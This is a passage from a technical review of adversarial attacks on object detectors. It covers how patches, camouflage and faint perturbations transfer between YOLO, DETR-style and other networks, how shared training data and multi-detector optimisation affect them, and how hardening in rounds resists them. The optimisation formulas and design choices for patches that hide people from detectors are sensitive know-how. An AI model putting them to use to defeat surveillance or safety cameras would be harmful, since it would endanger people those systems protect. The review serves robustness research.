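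The type of backbone seems to matter. DINO lost more mAP under OSFD when the source was Mask R-CNN, with its smaller Swin backbone, than when the source was YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. But it still kept about 60% of its mAP, so sharing a backbone family with the source did not remove its advantage.

Attacks can also fail to transfer between convolutional detectors. Winter and colleagues tried TOG, an older pixel-level attack, on two implementations of YOLOv3. It reduced mAP from 78.72% to 1.88% on the implementation used to generate it, but only from 75.84% to 59.47% on the other. Since an attack can lose most of its effect between two implementations of the same detector, its failure on DINO may have little to do with attention.

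### Why a visible patch may behave differently

Winter and colleagues deliberately left patches out. A faint perturbation is measured by how much it changes the image, whereas a patch is measured by its size, shape and conspicuousness, and the two have no common scale. The two kinds of attack also differ in ways that could affect transfer.

Most of the pixel-level attacks in the benchmark, including EBAD and OSFD, compute a new perturbation for every image. Each perturbation has to work on only one image, so it can exploit fine details of that image and of the network under attack. Optimising one patch for many photographs discards many patterns that depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, and the remaining patterns may transfer better to other detectors.

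Resizing an image can undo much of the effect of a faint perturbation. Winter and colleagues found that AFOG, a recent attack made directly on transformer detectors, cut DETR's mAP to 13.23%, but that mAP was 66.56% when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. They excluded AFOG from the main benchmark for this reason. A patch optimised at random sizes should be less affected by the resizing that many detectors perform before they process a frame.

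A patch can also replace black with white, whereas the OSFD perturbations changed no pixel value by more than about 7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attention may carry such a strong local signal to distant parts of the image. Cools and colleagues cite research in which changing just one of the squares that a ViT processes disrupted its output. If attention does spread the signal this way, a transformer could resist faint noise and still be vulnerable to a patch.

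There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A pixel-level attack alters the person's entire body and the background, but a patch leaves the head and legs untouched, and a network that draws on the whole image may recognise the person from those. The attacks in the benchmark also had different aims from most patches. None was a vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. DINO's resistance to the four attacks is therefore weak evidence about patches in either direction.

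### Resisting transfer and resisting attack

A transferred patch can fail against a detector simply because it was optimised on a different network. A detector is robust in the stronger sense if a patch or perturbation optimised on the detector itself also does little harm, which only a direct attack can test.

DINO with the Swin-L backbone fails such a test for faint perturbations. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues introduced AFOG in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* and ran it white-box on twelve transformer detectors. It reduced the mAP of DINO with Swin-L on COCO from 56.8 to 7.3, and that of DINO with a convolutional ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2 to 5.3. These are losses of 87% and 89%, so the transformer backbone gave almost no protection once the attack used the detector's own gradients. The resizing result suggests that a real camera system would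 weaken this attack, but the protection would come from the image processing, not the network.

For patches, the closest equivalent is PatchBandit. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) optimised a new patch for each image using only the scores returned by the target detector. They counted a patch as successful if it lowered the score of the image's top class by at least 0.25, to below 0.10. A patch could therefore succeed either by hiding a bicycle or by making the detector label it as a motorbike.

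| Target | Kind of network | Success rate | Median patch area |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | One-stage, convolutional | 77.5% | 8.32% of the image |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage, convolutional | 89.7% | 0.92% |
| YOLOS | Transformer | 59.1% | 8.32% |

YOLOS was the hardest of the three targets, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the images, using only the model's outputs, not its weights. An operator who had tested YOLOS only with patches from YOLOv5, and seen them fail, would have been wrong to conclude that it was safe.

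The gap between YOLOS and YOLOv5 also depends on patch size. With patches up to 80 pixels wide, MohajerAnsari and colleagues succeeded on 40% to 42% of images for YOLOS and 43% to 50% for YOLOv5. Larger patches added more successes on YOLOv5 than on YOLOS. Occlusion may contribute to that difference, and the study can't rule it out because it had no plain patches as controls.

The exact success rates may be unreliable. The success curves for YOLOv5 end at 65% to 70%, but the table reports 77.5%. The paper also reports a typical confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is inconsistent with a success rate of 89.7% if success requires a drop of 0.25. These discrepancies don't affect the claim that all three detectors can be attacked directly, but they make the ranking less certain.

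### A break or a gradual decline?

The evidence shows no sharp drop in the effectiveness of visible patches between convolutional and transformer detectors, and hardly any decline. The patches degraded RT-DETRv2 more than YOLOv8 and about as much as YOLO11. However, RT-DETRv2 is the only transformer target in this evidence and has a convolutional backbone, so the evidence does not cover detectors such as DINO with Swin-L or YOLOS. PatchBandit attacked YOLOS, but with patches made for YOLOS, so it did not test transfer.

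Faint perturbations are much less effective against one detector, and architecture is only one possible cause. FCOS and DETR give the cleanest comparison because they share a backbone type and were both trained on COCO, and there the transformer layers brought no consistent benefit. Mask R-CNN and DINO differ in the size of their Swin backbones and in how they predict boxes. They probably also differ in pretraining data, since public Swin-L weights usually come from ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection than the ImageNet-1k used for most Swin-T weights.

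Pretraining could affect a patch's success independently of architecture. Cools and colleagues compared two ViTs of the same design and reported success rates of 40.04% on the one they describe as pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 66.40% on the one pretrained on ImageNet-1k. They attribute the difference to the larger dataset. But they tested only one patch on each network, and optimised it for 3,024 steps on the more resistant network and 4,015 on the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

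The two DINO detectors that Yahn and colleagues attacked would make a better starting point. Testing the same YOLO patches on both would show how much the Swin-L backbone contributes. Adding a Swin-L version pretrained on ImageNet-1k would separate the effect of the backbone's design from that of its pretraining data.

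## Detectors trained on different data

An operator who retrains a detector on private images changes what the network has learned, even if its design stays the same. In 2024, Bayer and colleagues claimed "dataset transfer" but changed only the evaluation images, so they did not test the effect of retraining. An abstract may not make clear which kind of transfer a paper means. Wu and colleagues, for instance, list transfer "between datasets, object classes, and detector models", and "between datasets" could refer to the images used to train the detector, to train the patch or to test it.

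Some studies change the detector's training images. Manasut and colleagues trained YOLO networks on different collections of ship photographs. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas attacked drone-camera detectors, only some of which had been pretrained on COCO. Quaranta's study of drone detectors, which used two copies of each architecture, is another example.

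| Study | Detector-training data | Images used to make the attack | Evaluation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and colleagues (2024) | Same: COCO | Same: INRIA | Changed: INRIA, then COCO |
| Quaranta, published patches | Changed: real drone images, with or without synthetic ones | Same | Same |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Partly changed: drone footage, with or without COCO first | Same | Same |
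| Manasut and colleagues | Changed: seven combinations of ship datasets | Changed with the target | Changed with the target |

The ship study tests each target detector on its own set of images, which makes the results harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Shared training images

Much of the evidence on shared training data comes from Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG), a family of pixel-level attacks that Chow, Liu and colleagues published in 2020. TOG alters the whole image slightly, in small steps that follow the gradient of the detector's own training loss:

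x(t+1) = Π[x(t) − α · sign(∂L\*(x(t); O\*, W) / ∂x(t))].

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, W is the detector's frozen weights, and α is the step size. The operation Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, so the change stays faint. L\* is the training loss L or its negative, and O\* is the list of objects the attacker computes it against.

The choice of L\* and O\* determines how the detector fails. For a vanishing attack, L\* is the ordinary loss and O\* is empty, so each step changes the image to make the detector find nothing. For a fabrication attack, L\* is the negative loss and O\* is the detector's own list of predictions, so each step pushes the output away from those predictions and the detector reports objects that are not there. Other versions swap the labels or compute a single perturbation for many images. Despite its name, TOG does not need an objectness score.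 It uses the training loss, which every detector has, so the same procedure runs on both YOLOv3 and YOLOv8.

In *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors*, an AI-Cybersec@SGAI 2021 workshop paper, Staff, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used TOG to study how shared training images affect transfer. They trained Darknet models, the family of networks behind the early YOLO versions, on image sets that overlapped to different degrees, then measured how much the attacks harmed the source and target detectors. According to summaries by Manasut and colleagues and by Bayer and colleagues, attacks transferred better between detectors that shared more training data.

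A correlation of this kind can have two causes. Two detectors that share training photographs have learned from identical examples, but they have usually also learned from the same kind of scene, with similar cameras, distances and backgrounds. Any private training set offers an operator some protection if transfer depends on the exact photographs, but if it depends on the kind of scene, an attacker could collect similar pictures and do almost as well.

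An older experiment shows how strong transfer can be when one training set contains the other. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) reports tests on two Faster R-CNN detectors with the same design, one trained on VOC 2007 and the other on both VOC 2007 and VOC 2012. Pixel-level perturbations computed on the second detector cut the first's mAP from 58.70% to 13.14%, a relative loss of 78%. Perturbations computed on the first left the second with an mAP of 22.15%. These results show that adding the 2012 images gave little protection while the 2007 images remained in the training set. They don't show which direction of transfer was stronger, because the second detector was trained on more images and probably started from a higher mAP.

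### Forty-two ship detectors

Manasut and colleagues chose three public datasets that differ in the apparent size of the ships. ABOships-PLUS has 9,880 images taken from a sightseeing boat, and most of its vessels are small or medium-sized. SeaShips has 31,455 images, mostly of large vessels. SMD-Plus, from Singapore, has a more even mix of sizes. The datasets use different ship categories, so the researchers merged all the categories into a single class, "maritime object".

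They used each dataset alone, each pair, and all three together, which gives seven training sets. On each set they trained six networks, a larger and a smaller version each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. Every network started from public COCO weights and was trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. They then used each of the 42 detectors to attack all 42, itself included, for 1,764 source-target pairs.

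The paper's worked example uses two detectors, M1 and M2, which according to the paper's numbering have the same architecture, with M1 trained on ABOships-PLUS and M2 on SeaShips. To test whether attacks transfer from M1 to M2, the researchers used M1's gradients to compute a fabrication attack for each SeaShips validation image. The attack ran for ten steps, changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels per step and 8 in total, on a scale of 0 to 255. They then ran M2 on the altered images and recorded the proportional drop in its mAP compared with the clean images. M1 had never trained on SeaShips, but the attacker still had the exact images used to test M2.

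The 1,764 pairs can be sorted by what the source and target have in common.

| | Same ship data | Partly shared ship data | No shared ship data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 42 (white-box) | 180 | 72 |
| Different network design | 210 | 900 | 360 |

The last column adds up to 432 pairs. The paper gives 1,332 pairs without shared data and 432 with it, but these counts appear to be swapped. Only 12 of the 49 possible combinations of source and target data have no dataset in common, and each occurs with 36 combinations of networks, which makes 432 pairs without shared data. The averages elsewhere in the paper fit the labels, so the error seems to affect only the counts.

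Most of the attacks were weak. Over all targets, attacks from YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 each lowered mAP by an average of 10.9%, and attacks from YOLOv3-tiny lowered it by 8.6%. When source and target shared ship data, the averages were 12.8% for YOLOv5, 12.7% for YOLOv8, 10.1% for YOLOv3 and 8.0% for YOLOv3-tiny. With the corrected counts, the averages without shared data work out to about 5.0% for YOLOv5 and 5.5% for YOLOv8, less than half their averages with shared data. The same calculation gives 10.7% for YOLOv3-tiny, which is higher than its average with shared data. This differs so much from the other two results that one of the printed averages may be wrong.

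Manasut and colleagues used rank tests, which check whether one group's results tend to be higher than another's. The source detector's architecture made a clear difference when the detectors shared ship data (p = 2 × 10⁻¹¹), but they found no detectable difference without shared data (p = 0.76). They take this to mean that architecture may not matter to an attacker without access to the target's data. A difference could also be harder to detect in that case because the attacks have an average effect of only about 5% and the group is only a third as large.

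Training the source detector on more datasets improved patch transfer only by making the source more likely to share training data with the target. Patches made on sources trained on all three datasets lowered the target's mAP by 11.2% on average, compared with 9.4% for sources trained on one (p = 0.03). But a source trained on all three shares data with every target. Among pairs with no dataset in common, patches from sources trained on two datasets did not transfer significantly better than patches from sources trained on one (p = 0.22).

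Some attacks raised the target's accuracy. A perturbation that does not exploit the target's weaknesses may have little more effect than faint noise, which can raise the score of a correct, low-confidence detection as easily as lower it. Small accidental gains are therefore unsurprising in groups where attacks reduce accuracy by only a few per cent on average.

### The difficulty of the test images

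For sources trained on a single dataset, the benefit of overlap in training data seems to vary widely, judging by the averages below. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because each of these sources shares data with four of the seven training sets.

| Source trained on | All targets | Targets with no shared ship data | Targets with shared ship data (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
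| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% | 21.9% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| SMD-Plus | 9.1% | 7.4% | 10.3% |

When the source detector was trained on ABOships-PLUS, targets that share its training data are harmed ten times as much as targets that don't. For SeaShips, targets with shared data are harmed slightly less. The test images probably explain the difference. Manasut and colleagues found that detectors tested on any combination of datasets that included ABOships-PLUS lost more mAP, which they attribute to its small ships blending into the background. For a source trained on ABOships-PLUS, only the targets with shared data are tested on these images, so the targets without shared data are all relatively hard to disturb.

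This also undermines the study's conclusion that sources trained on SeaShips or SMD-Plus produce better attacks than those trained on ABOships-PLUS when the source and target training data don't overlap. The three groups of sources were tested on different sets of targets in that comparison. Sources trained on SeaShips or SMD-Plus were tested mostly on detectors that had ABOships-PLUS in their training data, while sources trained on ABOships-PLUS were tested on no such detectors.

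Comparing only targets whose training data included ABOships-PLUS roughly corrects for differences in target difficulty. Sources trained on SeaShips had three kinds of target without shared data, two of which included ABOships-PLUS. Even if all the harm fell on those two, they lost only 9.6% of their mAP on average. The corresponding limit for sources trained on SMD-Plus is 11.1%. Sources trained on ABOships-PLUS reduced the mAP of targets that included that dataset by 21.9%, or by at least 18% when white-box attacks are excluded. Shared data therefore seems to have increased the harm by more than half, and perhaps doubled it, on targets of similar difficulty. This estimate assumes that the attacks did not, on average, improve the third kind of target.

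This agrees with the direction Staff and colleagues found. The three datasets differ in both their photographs and their kinds of scene, so the result doesn't separate the effect of sharing one from the effect of sharing the other. All 42 detectors also started from COCO weights, so even those with "no shared data" are related. Transfer between detectors with nothing in common could be even weaker.

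The merged class also removes a difficulty that real retraining often creates. An operator may replace "person" with "worker in helmet" and "worker without helmet", and a patch optimised to lower one score then has to lower two others. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues studied image classifiers with different training data and label sets, and first had to match the source's classes to the target's. Their attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, so the mismatch may matter less for a vanishing attack. The ship detectors cannot test this because their classes were merged.

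### Patches on retrained detectors

Shrestha and colleagues tested a patch on detectors with the same final training data but different starting weights. They trained a small and a large YOLOv5 on VisDrone, a collection of over 10,000 drone images, to find cars, buses, trucks and people. One copy of each network started from COCO weights, and the other was trained from scratch.

The patch for the transfer test targeted cars and covered 30% of the bounding box. Shrestha and colleagues optimised it on the small network that had started from COCO weights. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed a car that it had detected without the patch.

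| Target | Start of training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 Small, the source | COCO weights | 78.1% |
| YOLOv5 Small | From scratch | 75.7% |
| YOLOv5 Large | COCO weights | 79.0% |
| YOLOv5 Large | From scratch | 69.0% |

The patch lost only 2.4 percentage points on the small network trained from scratch. The paper's abstract rounds the resulting success rate to up to 75% for other "initializations". For other "architectures" it gives up to 78%, slightly below the 79.0% in the results. The word "architectures" overstates the difference between the networks, because YOLOv5 Small and YOLOv5 Large are size variants of one generation.

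On the large network, the patch did ten points better when the target had also started from COCO weights. This might mean that a common starting point helps a patch transfer, but Shrestha and colleagues describe all the changes as within the error of their repeated experiments. The test can rule out a collapse, but if a fall from 78.1% to 69.0% is within the error, it cannot detect an effect of a few points.

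Part of each success rate comes from the patch covering the car. On the source detector, a patch of random noise lowered the AP for cars from 0.87 to 0.70, and an optimised patch lowered it to 0.27, so occlusion accounted for a little over a quarter of the drop. Occlusion would have accounted for far more of the drop for trucks, where noise alone lowered AP from 0.46 to 0.14. These AP figures come from a white-box test with separate patches. But noise lowered the AP for cars by similar amounts on all four networks (0.13 to 0.17), so differences in occlusion are unlikely to hide a large loss of transfer.

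The experiment makes a larger change than a new random seed would. A new seed changes the order of the images and any randomly chosen starting weights. Training from scratch instead of from COCO weights changes all the starting weights and removes every COCO image from the network's training. A patch that still works after this larger change would probably also work after a change of seed, at least on this architecture and these data.

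Labarbarie and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they transferred patches to a YOLO network with different weights. Their vanishing patch kept only 3% of its effect. It sat in a corner of the image and could affect detection only through the detector's use of context, whereas the drone patch lay directly on the car. Two networks may learn similar features for a car's roof but differ in how a distant corner affects their decisions. If that is the explanation, resistance to the corner patch is little evidence that a detector would resist a patch worn on the body.

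Quaranta compared two copies of each drone detector, one trained with added synthetic images and one without. Adding these images made the most harmful published patch more effective on YOLOv5 and YOLOv10 but less effective on YOLOv8.

The case that probably matters most in industry is a patch-maker who downloads the public COCO weights, optimises a patch for people, and uses it against a detector that an operator has fine-tuned on private images of people. None of these three tests covers that case. Shrestha and colleagues kept the final training images the same, while Quaranta changed them but used patches designed for other objects.

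### From TOG to patches

The effect sizes in the ship study should not be applied to patches. TOG transfers poorly even when a change of training data is not the obvious cause, as Winter and colleagues found with two implementations of YOLOv3. A drop of 5% on a ship detector trained on other data therefore does not measure the effect of the new data, because TOG might have lost most of its strength even on a copy retrained on the same data. Manasut and colleagues could not check this, because whenever their source and target had the same design and training data, the two were the same network.

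Another difference is that TOG computed a new perturbation for every test image, whereas a single patch has to work on many. This may make patches less sensitive than TOG to a change of training data. The 75.7% success rate on the drone detector trained from scratch is consistent with this, but that detector was trained on the same VisDrone images as the source detector.

The kind of error differs as well. Manasut and colleagues used only fabrication attacks, which lower mAP by adding false ships. A false ship can appear anywhere on the water, while a vanishing patch must suppress a detection where the person stands. A detector trained on other data could resist one kind of attack and still be easy to fool with the other.

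The direction of the effect is more likely to generalise. Staff and colleagues, the ship study and the VOC experiment all used attacks that follow the gradients of a source network, as most patch optimisation does. Those gradients depend on what the source has learned, so sharing training data with the target plausibly helps a patch too. A public training set is therefore a potential weakness for an operator, because an attacker can train a source detector on the same images without access to the operator's network. It is still uncertain how much a private training set would reduce the danger from patches.

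TOG's developers have also used it to optimise confined patches, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Repeating the ship study with TOG patches and TOG perturbations on the same 42 detectors would show directly whether the two respond to training data in the same way.

### Crossing architecture with data

A study that varied architecture and training data independently would need at least two network designs, such as YOLOv8 and YOLO11, and three training sets. Two of the sets would be halves of one collection, with the same kind of scene but no photographs in common. The third would come from another collection. Training each combination with two random seeds would give 12 detectors.

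| Change from source to target | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| New seed only | Loss from retraining alone |
| Other half of the same collection | Effect of not sharing the exact photographs |
| Another collection | Added effect of a different kind of scene |
| Other design, same images | Effect of architecture |
| Other design, another collection | Whether the two effects add up |

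All the patches would have to be trained on the same images, and every detector would have to be tested on the same images, which the ship study did not do. A detector trained on another collection would have a lower clean score on those test images, so each target would also need its own white-box patches and grey patches to make the results comparable as transfer ratios.

In an invented example, a patch has a transfer ratio of 0.90 on a copy of the detector trained with a new seed, 0.60 on a detector trained on another collection, and 0.70 on a detector with another design trained on the same images. Losses should be measured from the 0.90 baseline, not from 1, so new data leaves two thirds of the baseline and a new design leaves 78%. If the two effects are independent, changing both should leave a ratio of about 0.47. A measured ratio of 0.60 would mean that the new design gave no further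 protection once the data had changed. There may be such an interaction in the ship study, where the source detector's design stopped mattering when the detectors shared no ship data, but the weakness of the study's attacks could produce the same pattern.

With four patches per source, the study would need 48 patches. At the three and a half hours per patch that Bayer and colleagues reported in 2026, making them would take a week on one high-end graphics card, plus the time to train the 12 detectors. Part of the analysis needs no new experiment, because the 1,764 ship results already include 72 pairs with the same design and no shared ship data, and 210 with the same data and different designs. Manasut and colleagues grouped their results by the source's architecture, not by whether the target had the same one, so their tests do not compare these two groups.

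The 12 detectors should be trained from scratch, since starting from COCO weights would give them all shared pretraining. Repeating the grid with every detector fine-tuned from the same COCO weights would show how much of a patch's effect transfers because of that shared pretraining, even when the operator's own images are private.

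## Experiments that change the patch or retrain the detector

Published detectors differ in several ways at once, so a transfer table can show how much of a patch's effect survives on another detector, but not what limits it. Experimenters can learn more by changing either the patch or the detector's training. If a patch fails on other detectors because it exploits quirks of the one detector it was optimised on, optimising it on several should make it work better on a detector outside that group. If detectors stay vulnerable because their training never included patches, adding patched images to the training data should protect them more than a new architecture does.

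### One patch for several detectors

The usual way to make a multi-detector patch is to average the losses. For K source detectors, the patch-maker minimises

L(P) = (1/K) · Σ L(k, P),

where P is the patch and L(k, P) is its loss on detector k. At every step, the patch-maker runs all K detectors on the same patched images and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the average. A pattern that fools only one detector lowers only one term of the sum, so the average favours patterns that fool several. Whether such patterns also fool an outsider has to be tested on detectors left out of the sum.

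Shapira and colleagues applied this method to their label-switch patches, which make a detector classify a car as a bus. They tested the patches on Faster R-CNN, which they never used as a source. Patches optimised on a single YOLO version relabelled between 17.9% and 47.8% of the cars, while a patch optimised on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s together relabelled 56.9%, nine percentage points more than the best single-source patch. However, the joint patch was up to 13 points weaker on its three sources than the patches made for each of them.

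Shapira and colleagues also optimised a patch on two detectors, almost certainly YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s. The patch succeeded on 88% of cars on YOLOv4 and 85.6% on YOLOv5s, but only 29.7% on YOLOv3, the oldest of the three. The table's caption lists the sources as YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, which would make the 85.6% a case of transfer to a newer generation, but a patch optimised on YOLOv3 would be unlikely to perform worst on that detector.

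In *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) optimised camouflage for the whole surface of a simulated truck, averaging the loss over combinations of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 networks. They then tested it on a newer generation, YOLOv10. The table gives the AP for the truck, on a scale from 0 to 1.

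| Texture optimised on | YOLOv10n | YOLOv10l | YOLOv10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.039 | 0.227 | 0.198 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.306 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| YOLOv8n and x | 0.078 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| YOLOv8n, m and x | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5m and YOLOv3 | Not reported | 0.069 | Not reported |

A texture of random pixels left YOLOv10l with an AP of 0.574, so every optimised texture kept much of its effect on the newer version. The combinations were more effective than single-source textures on the two larger networks, but on YOLOv10n the texture from YOLOv8n alone was the most effective. Throughout the study, textures worked best on networks similar in size to their source. Averaging over several sizes therefore mainly helps an attacker who doesn't know which size the operator runs.

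Against YOLOv10l, a patch optimised on three sizes of YOLOv8 did as well as one optimised on a mixture of YOLO versions, so including older generations did not help. Across all 12 detectors outside the optimisation, the mixture did better, with a mean AP of 0.097 compared with 0.130 for YOLOv8 alone. Dimitriu and colleagues credit the diversity of its architectures and sizes. However, the mixture was less diverse than its version numbers suggest, because its YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models used Ultralytics' updated "u" weights, which have the YOLOv8 head.

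The same mixture lowered a DINO detector's AP to 0.080, compared with 0.719 for random pixels. DINO was the detector most resistant to faint perturbations in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, though the backbone may have differed. RT-DETR kept the highest AP, at 0.272. Both results suggest strong transfer from convolutional sources to transformer detectors, at least for a pattern that covers the whole object.

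A fully covered truck gives the optimiser far more surface to work with than a patch on a person's chest, so these figures probably overstate what a multi-detector patch could do. Dimitriu and colleagues also did not optimise a texture on YOLOv10 itself, so a transfer ratio cannot be calculated. The scene mattered as much as the choice of source detectors. Mean AP with the mixture texture rose from 0.097 by day to 0.264 at night, above the daytime figure for a texture made on YOLOv8x alone.

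### When the average works badly

A patch's average loss across detectors can fall because the patch gets better against an easily fooled detector while hardly affecting a more resistant one. Suppose the loss is a detector's confidence that a person is present, and a detection requires a confidence of 0.5. A patch with losses of 0.1 and 0.7 on two detectors hides the person from only one of them, while a patch with losses of 0.4 and 0.4 has the same average but hides the person from both.

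In *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared the plain average with single-source patches and with a method that adjusts the weights. They optimised the joint patches on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so YOLOv4 was a newer generation that the optimisation had not used. The attack this time was an ordinary patch on people. The table gives the AP on INRIA images, with each detector's clean detections as the ground truth. The transfer ratios use the grey patch as the occlusion control and YOLOv4's own patch, which reduced its AP to 4.37%, as the white-box result.

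| Patch | YOLOv4 | Transfer ratio on YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 66.52% | 0 | 60.93% | 52.86% |
| YOLOv2 | 12.89% | 0.86 | 4.74% | 22.05% |
| YOLOv3 | 44.39% | 0.36 | 39.85% | 38.84% |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.89% | 0.90 | 10.18% | 18.19% |
| All three, plain average | 16.49% | 0.80 | 27.10% | 38.89% |
| All three, adjusted weights | 3.94% | 1.01 | 6.81% | 8.89% |

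The patch made on a plain average of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN did less harm to all three left-out detectors than a patch made on YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN alone. Yan and colleagues nevertheless say that joint optimisation improves transfer, because they compare it with weaker patches, such as the one made on YOLOv3 alone.

One remedy is to replace the equal weights with a min-max problem:

min over P, max over w, of Σ w(k) · L(k, P),

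where the weights w(k) are never negative and add up to 1. The inner step looks for the weights that make the total loss as large as possible, which moves weight to the detector that the patch affects least. The outer step then changes the patch to lower that total. In its pure form, the method puts all the weight on the worst case. Practical versions usually keep the weights from straying too far from equality, because otherwise the optimisation can jump back and forth between detectors. *DOEPatch* (2023) takes this idea from adversarial training, which is also a contest between two sides, and uses it to adjust the balance between detectors while the patch is still changing. The weighting evens out the effect on the sources. It contains no term for a detector outside the group, so any benefit there is indirect.

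Yan and colleagues instead calculate each detector's weight from two ratios, which compare the current loss on that detector with the detector's confidence on clean images and with the loss's own recent average. A detector gets more weight if it still resists the patch or if progress on it has stalled. The resulting patch harmed YOLOv4 slightly more than a patch trained on YOLOv4 alone.

The size of this gain needs confirmation. When Yan and colleagues used only one of the two ratios, YOLOv4 kept an AP of 24.87% or 21.98%, so the attack was weaker than with the plain average. It would be surprising if two corrections that each weakened the attack became so effective together. Repeated runs with new random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

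### Conflicting gradients

New weights cannot fully solve the problem if two detectors require opposite changes to the same pixels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, studied this conflict with camouflage for simulated cars. They are a different group from the makers of DPATCH. For two detectors a and b, they computed the gradients g(a) and g(b), which give the direction in which each texture pixel should change, and compared them by cosine similarity:

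S(a, b) = g(a) · g(b) / (|g(a)| |g(b)|).

A value of 1 means that the two detectors' gradients point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. In an invented example with two pixels, the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) have a similarity of −0.71 and sum to (1, 2). The changes to the second pixel have the same sign and add together, but the larger changes to the first pixel have opposite signs and mostly cancel out.

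The conflict can also vary across the texture, as two detectors' gradients may point to opposite changes on a car's door but similar ones on its roof. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the texture into small regions, adjust the gradients in each so that no detector dominates, and then give more weight to the detectors that still detect the car. They counted an attack as a success if the detector's confidence in the car dropped below 50%. Adjusting the gradients over the whole texture at once lowered the success rate from 82% to 71% on left-out convolutional detectors and from 80% to 74% on left-out transformers.

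The four source detectors were YOLOv3, the convolutional ConvNeXt and two transformer-based networks, Swin-T and ViTDet. Liu and colleagues chose them from a larger pool because their gradients were unusually dissimilar. The camouflage succeeded less often on these sources (77%) than on the detectors left out, possibly because choosing for dissimilarity put the detectors that were hardest to fool among the sources.

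The variety of sources mattered more than their number. Patches made on Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two closely related designs, transferred far worse than patches made on pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Going from two sources to four improved transfer, but adding RTMDet as a fifth hardly helped, because its gradients resembled those already covered. Zhu and colleagues found that a patch made on YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN lowered mAP more than any patch made on two of them, but they settled on two because optimising with the third took much more computation.

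Liu and colleagues conclude that sources should be neither too similar nor too different. Their results support avoiding sources that are too similar more than avoiding ones that are too different, because their selection procedure always adds the most dissimilar remaining candidate.

They also attribute part of the transfer to a loss term that weakens and flattens the detectors' internal features on the car. Without this term, the attack's success rate fell by 13 points on convolutional detectors that weren't used to train the patch, and by 15 points on transformers that weren't used. But it fell by 19 points on the detectors that were used, so the term seems to strengthen the attack in general rather than specifically help it transfer.

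Gradient conflict may explain why the plain average worked for Dimitriu and colleagues, who averaged over related YOLO networks, but failed for Yan and colleagues, who combined two early YOLO versions with a two-stage detector. When Liu and colleagues ran the truck method with less similar sources, it transferred worse than a rival method with a single source. The explanation is tentative because Yan and colleagues did not measure gradients and a patch has far fewer pixels than a truck's surface.

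Optimising an attack against several detectors can therefore make it more effective against a newer generation. The newest YOLO version in these results is YOLOv4 for true patches and YOLOv10 for full-body camouflage. The YOLOv4 result also shows that adding source detectors can weaken a patch, so an attack optimised on three detectors isn't necessarily a harder test than the best attack optimised on one.

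### Hardening in rounds

Hardening retrains the detector instead of changing the patch. In 2026 experiments, Bayer and colleagues repeatedly hardened YOLOv10b, a medium-to-large variant, and made new patches after each round. They call the number of rounds the "order". The ordinary YOLOv10b has order 0, and a patch optimised on it is a first-order patch. Retraining the detector with that patch produces a first-order detector, a patch optimised on that detector is a second-order patch, and so on.

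To retrain the detector, Bayer and colleagues pasted patches onto about a quarter of the labelled people in COCO's training images and left the labels unchanged. If too many people wear a patch, the detector may learn to treat the patch as part of a person and report people where there are none, but if too few do, it learns little resistance to patches.

The study retrained detectors in four settings, adding either one or three new patches per round, with or without the patches from earlier rounds. In each setting, Bayer and colleagues tested every hardened detector against patches from every round. The test patches came from the same procedure but were not used in retraining, so a detector could not succeed just by memorising their pixels. The researchers then tried the patches on 21 unhardened detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLO12.

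| New patches per round | Earlier patches | Hardened YOLOv10b | Patches tested on 21 unhardened detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Left out | Resists first-round patches better than the original; weak against later ones | Second round stronger than first, then a slight decline |
| Three | Left out | Resists patches from its own round; loses much of this in the next | Second round stronger than first, then a steep decline |
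| One | Kept | Keeps its resistance to earlier patches | Uneven tendency to grow stronger |
| Three | Kept | The same, with higher AP overall | Uneven tendency to grow stronger |

Hardening did little harm to ordinary detection. When each round used one new patch and no earlier ones, clean AP stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 through five rounds. Protection against patches was limited in this setting, where they lowered AP by 0.10 more than plain grey patches on average and by 0.16 more in the worst case. First-round patches harmed all the hardened detectors less than the original, but patches from later rounds did much more harm.

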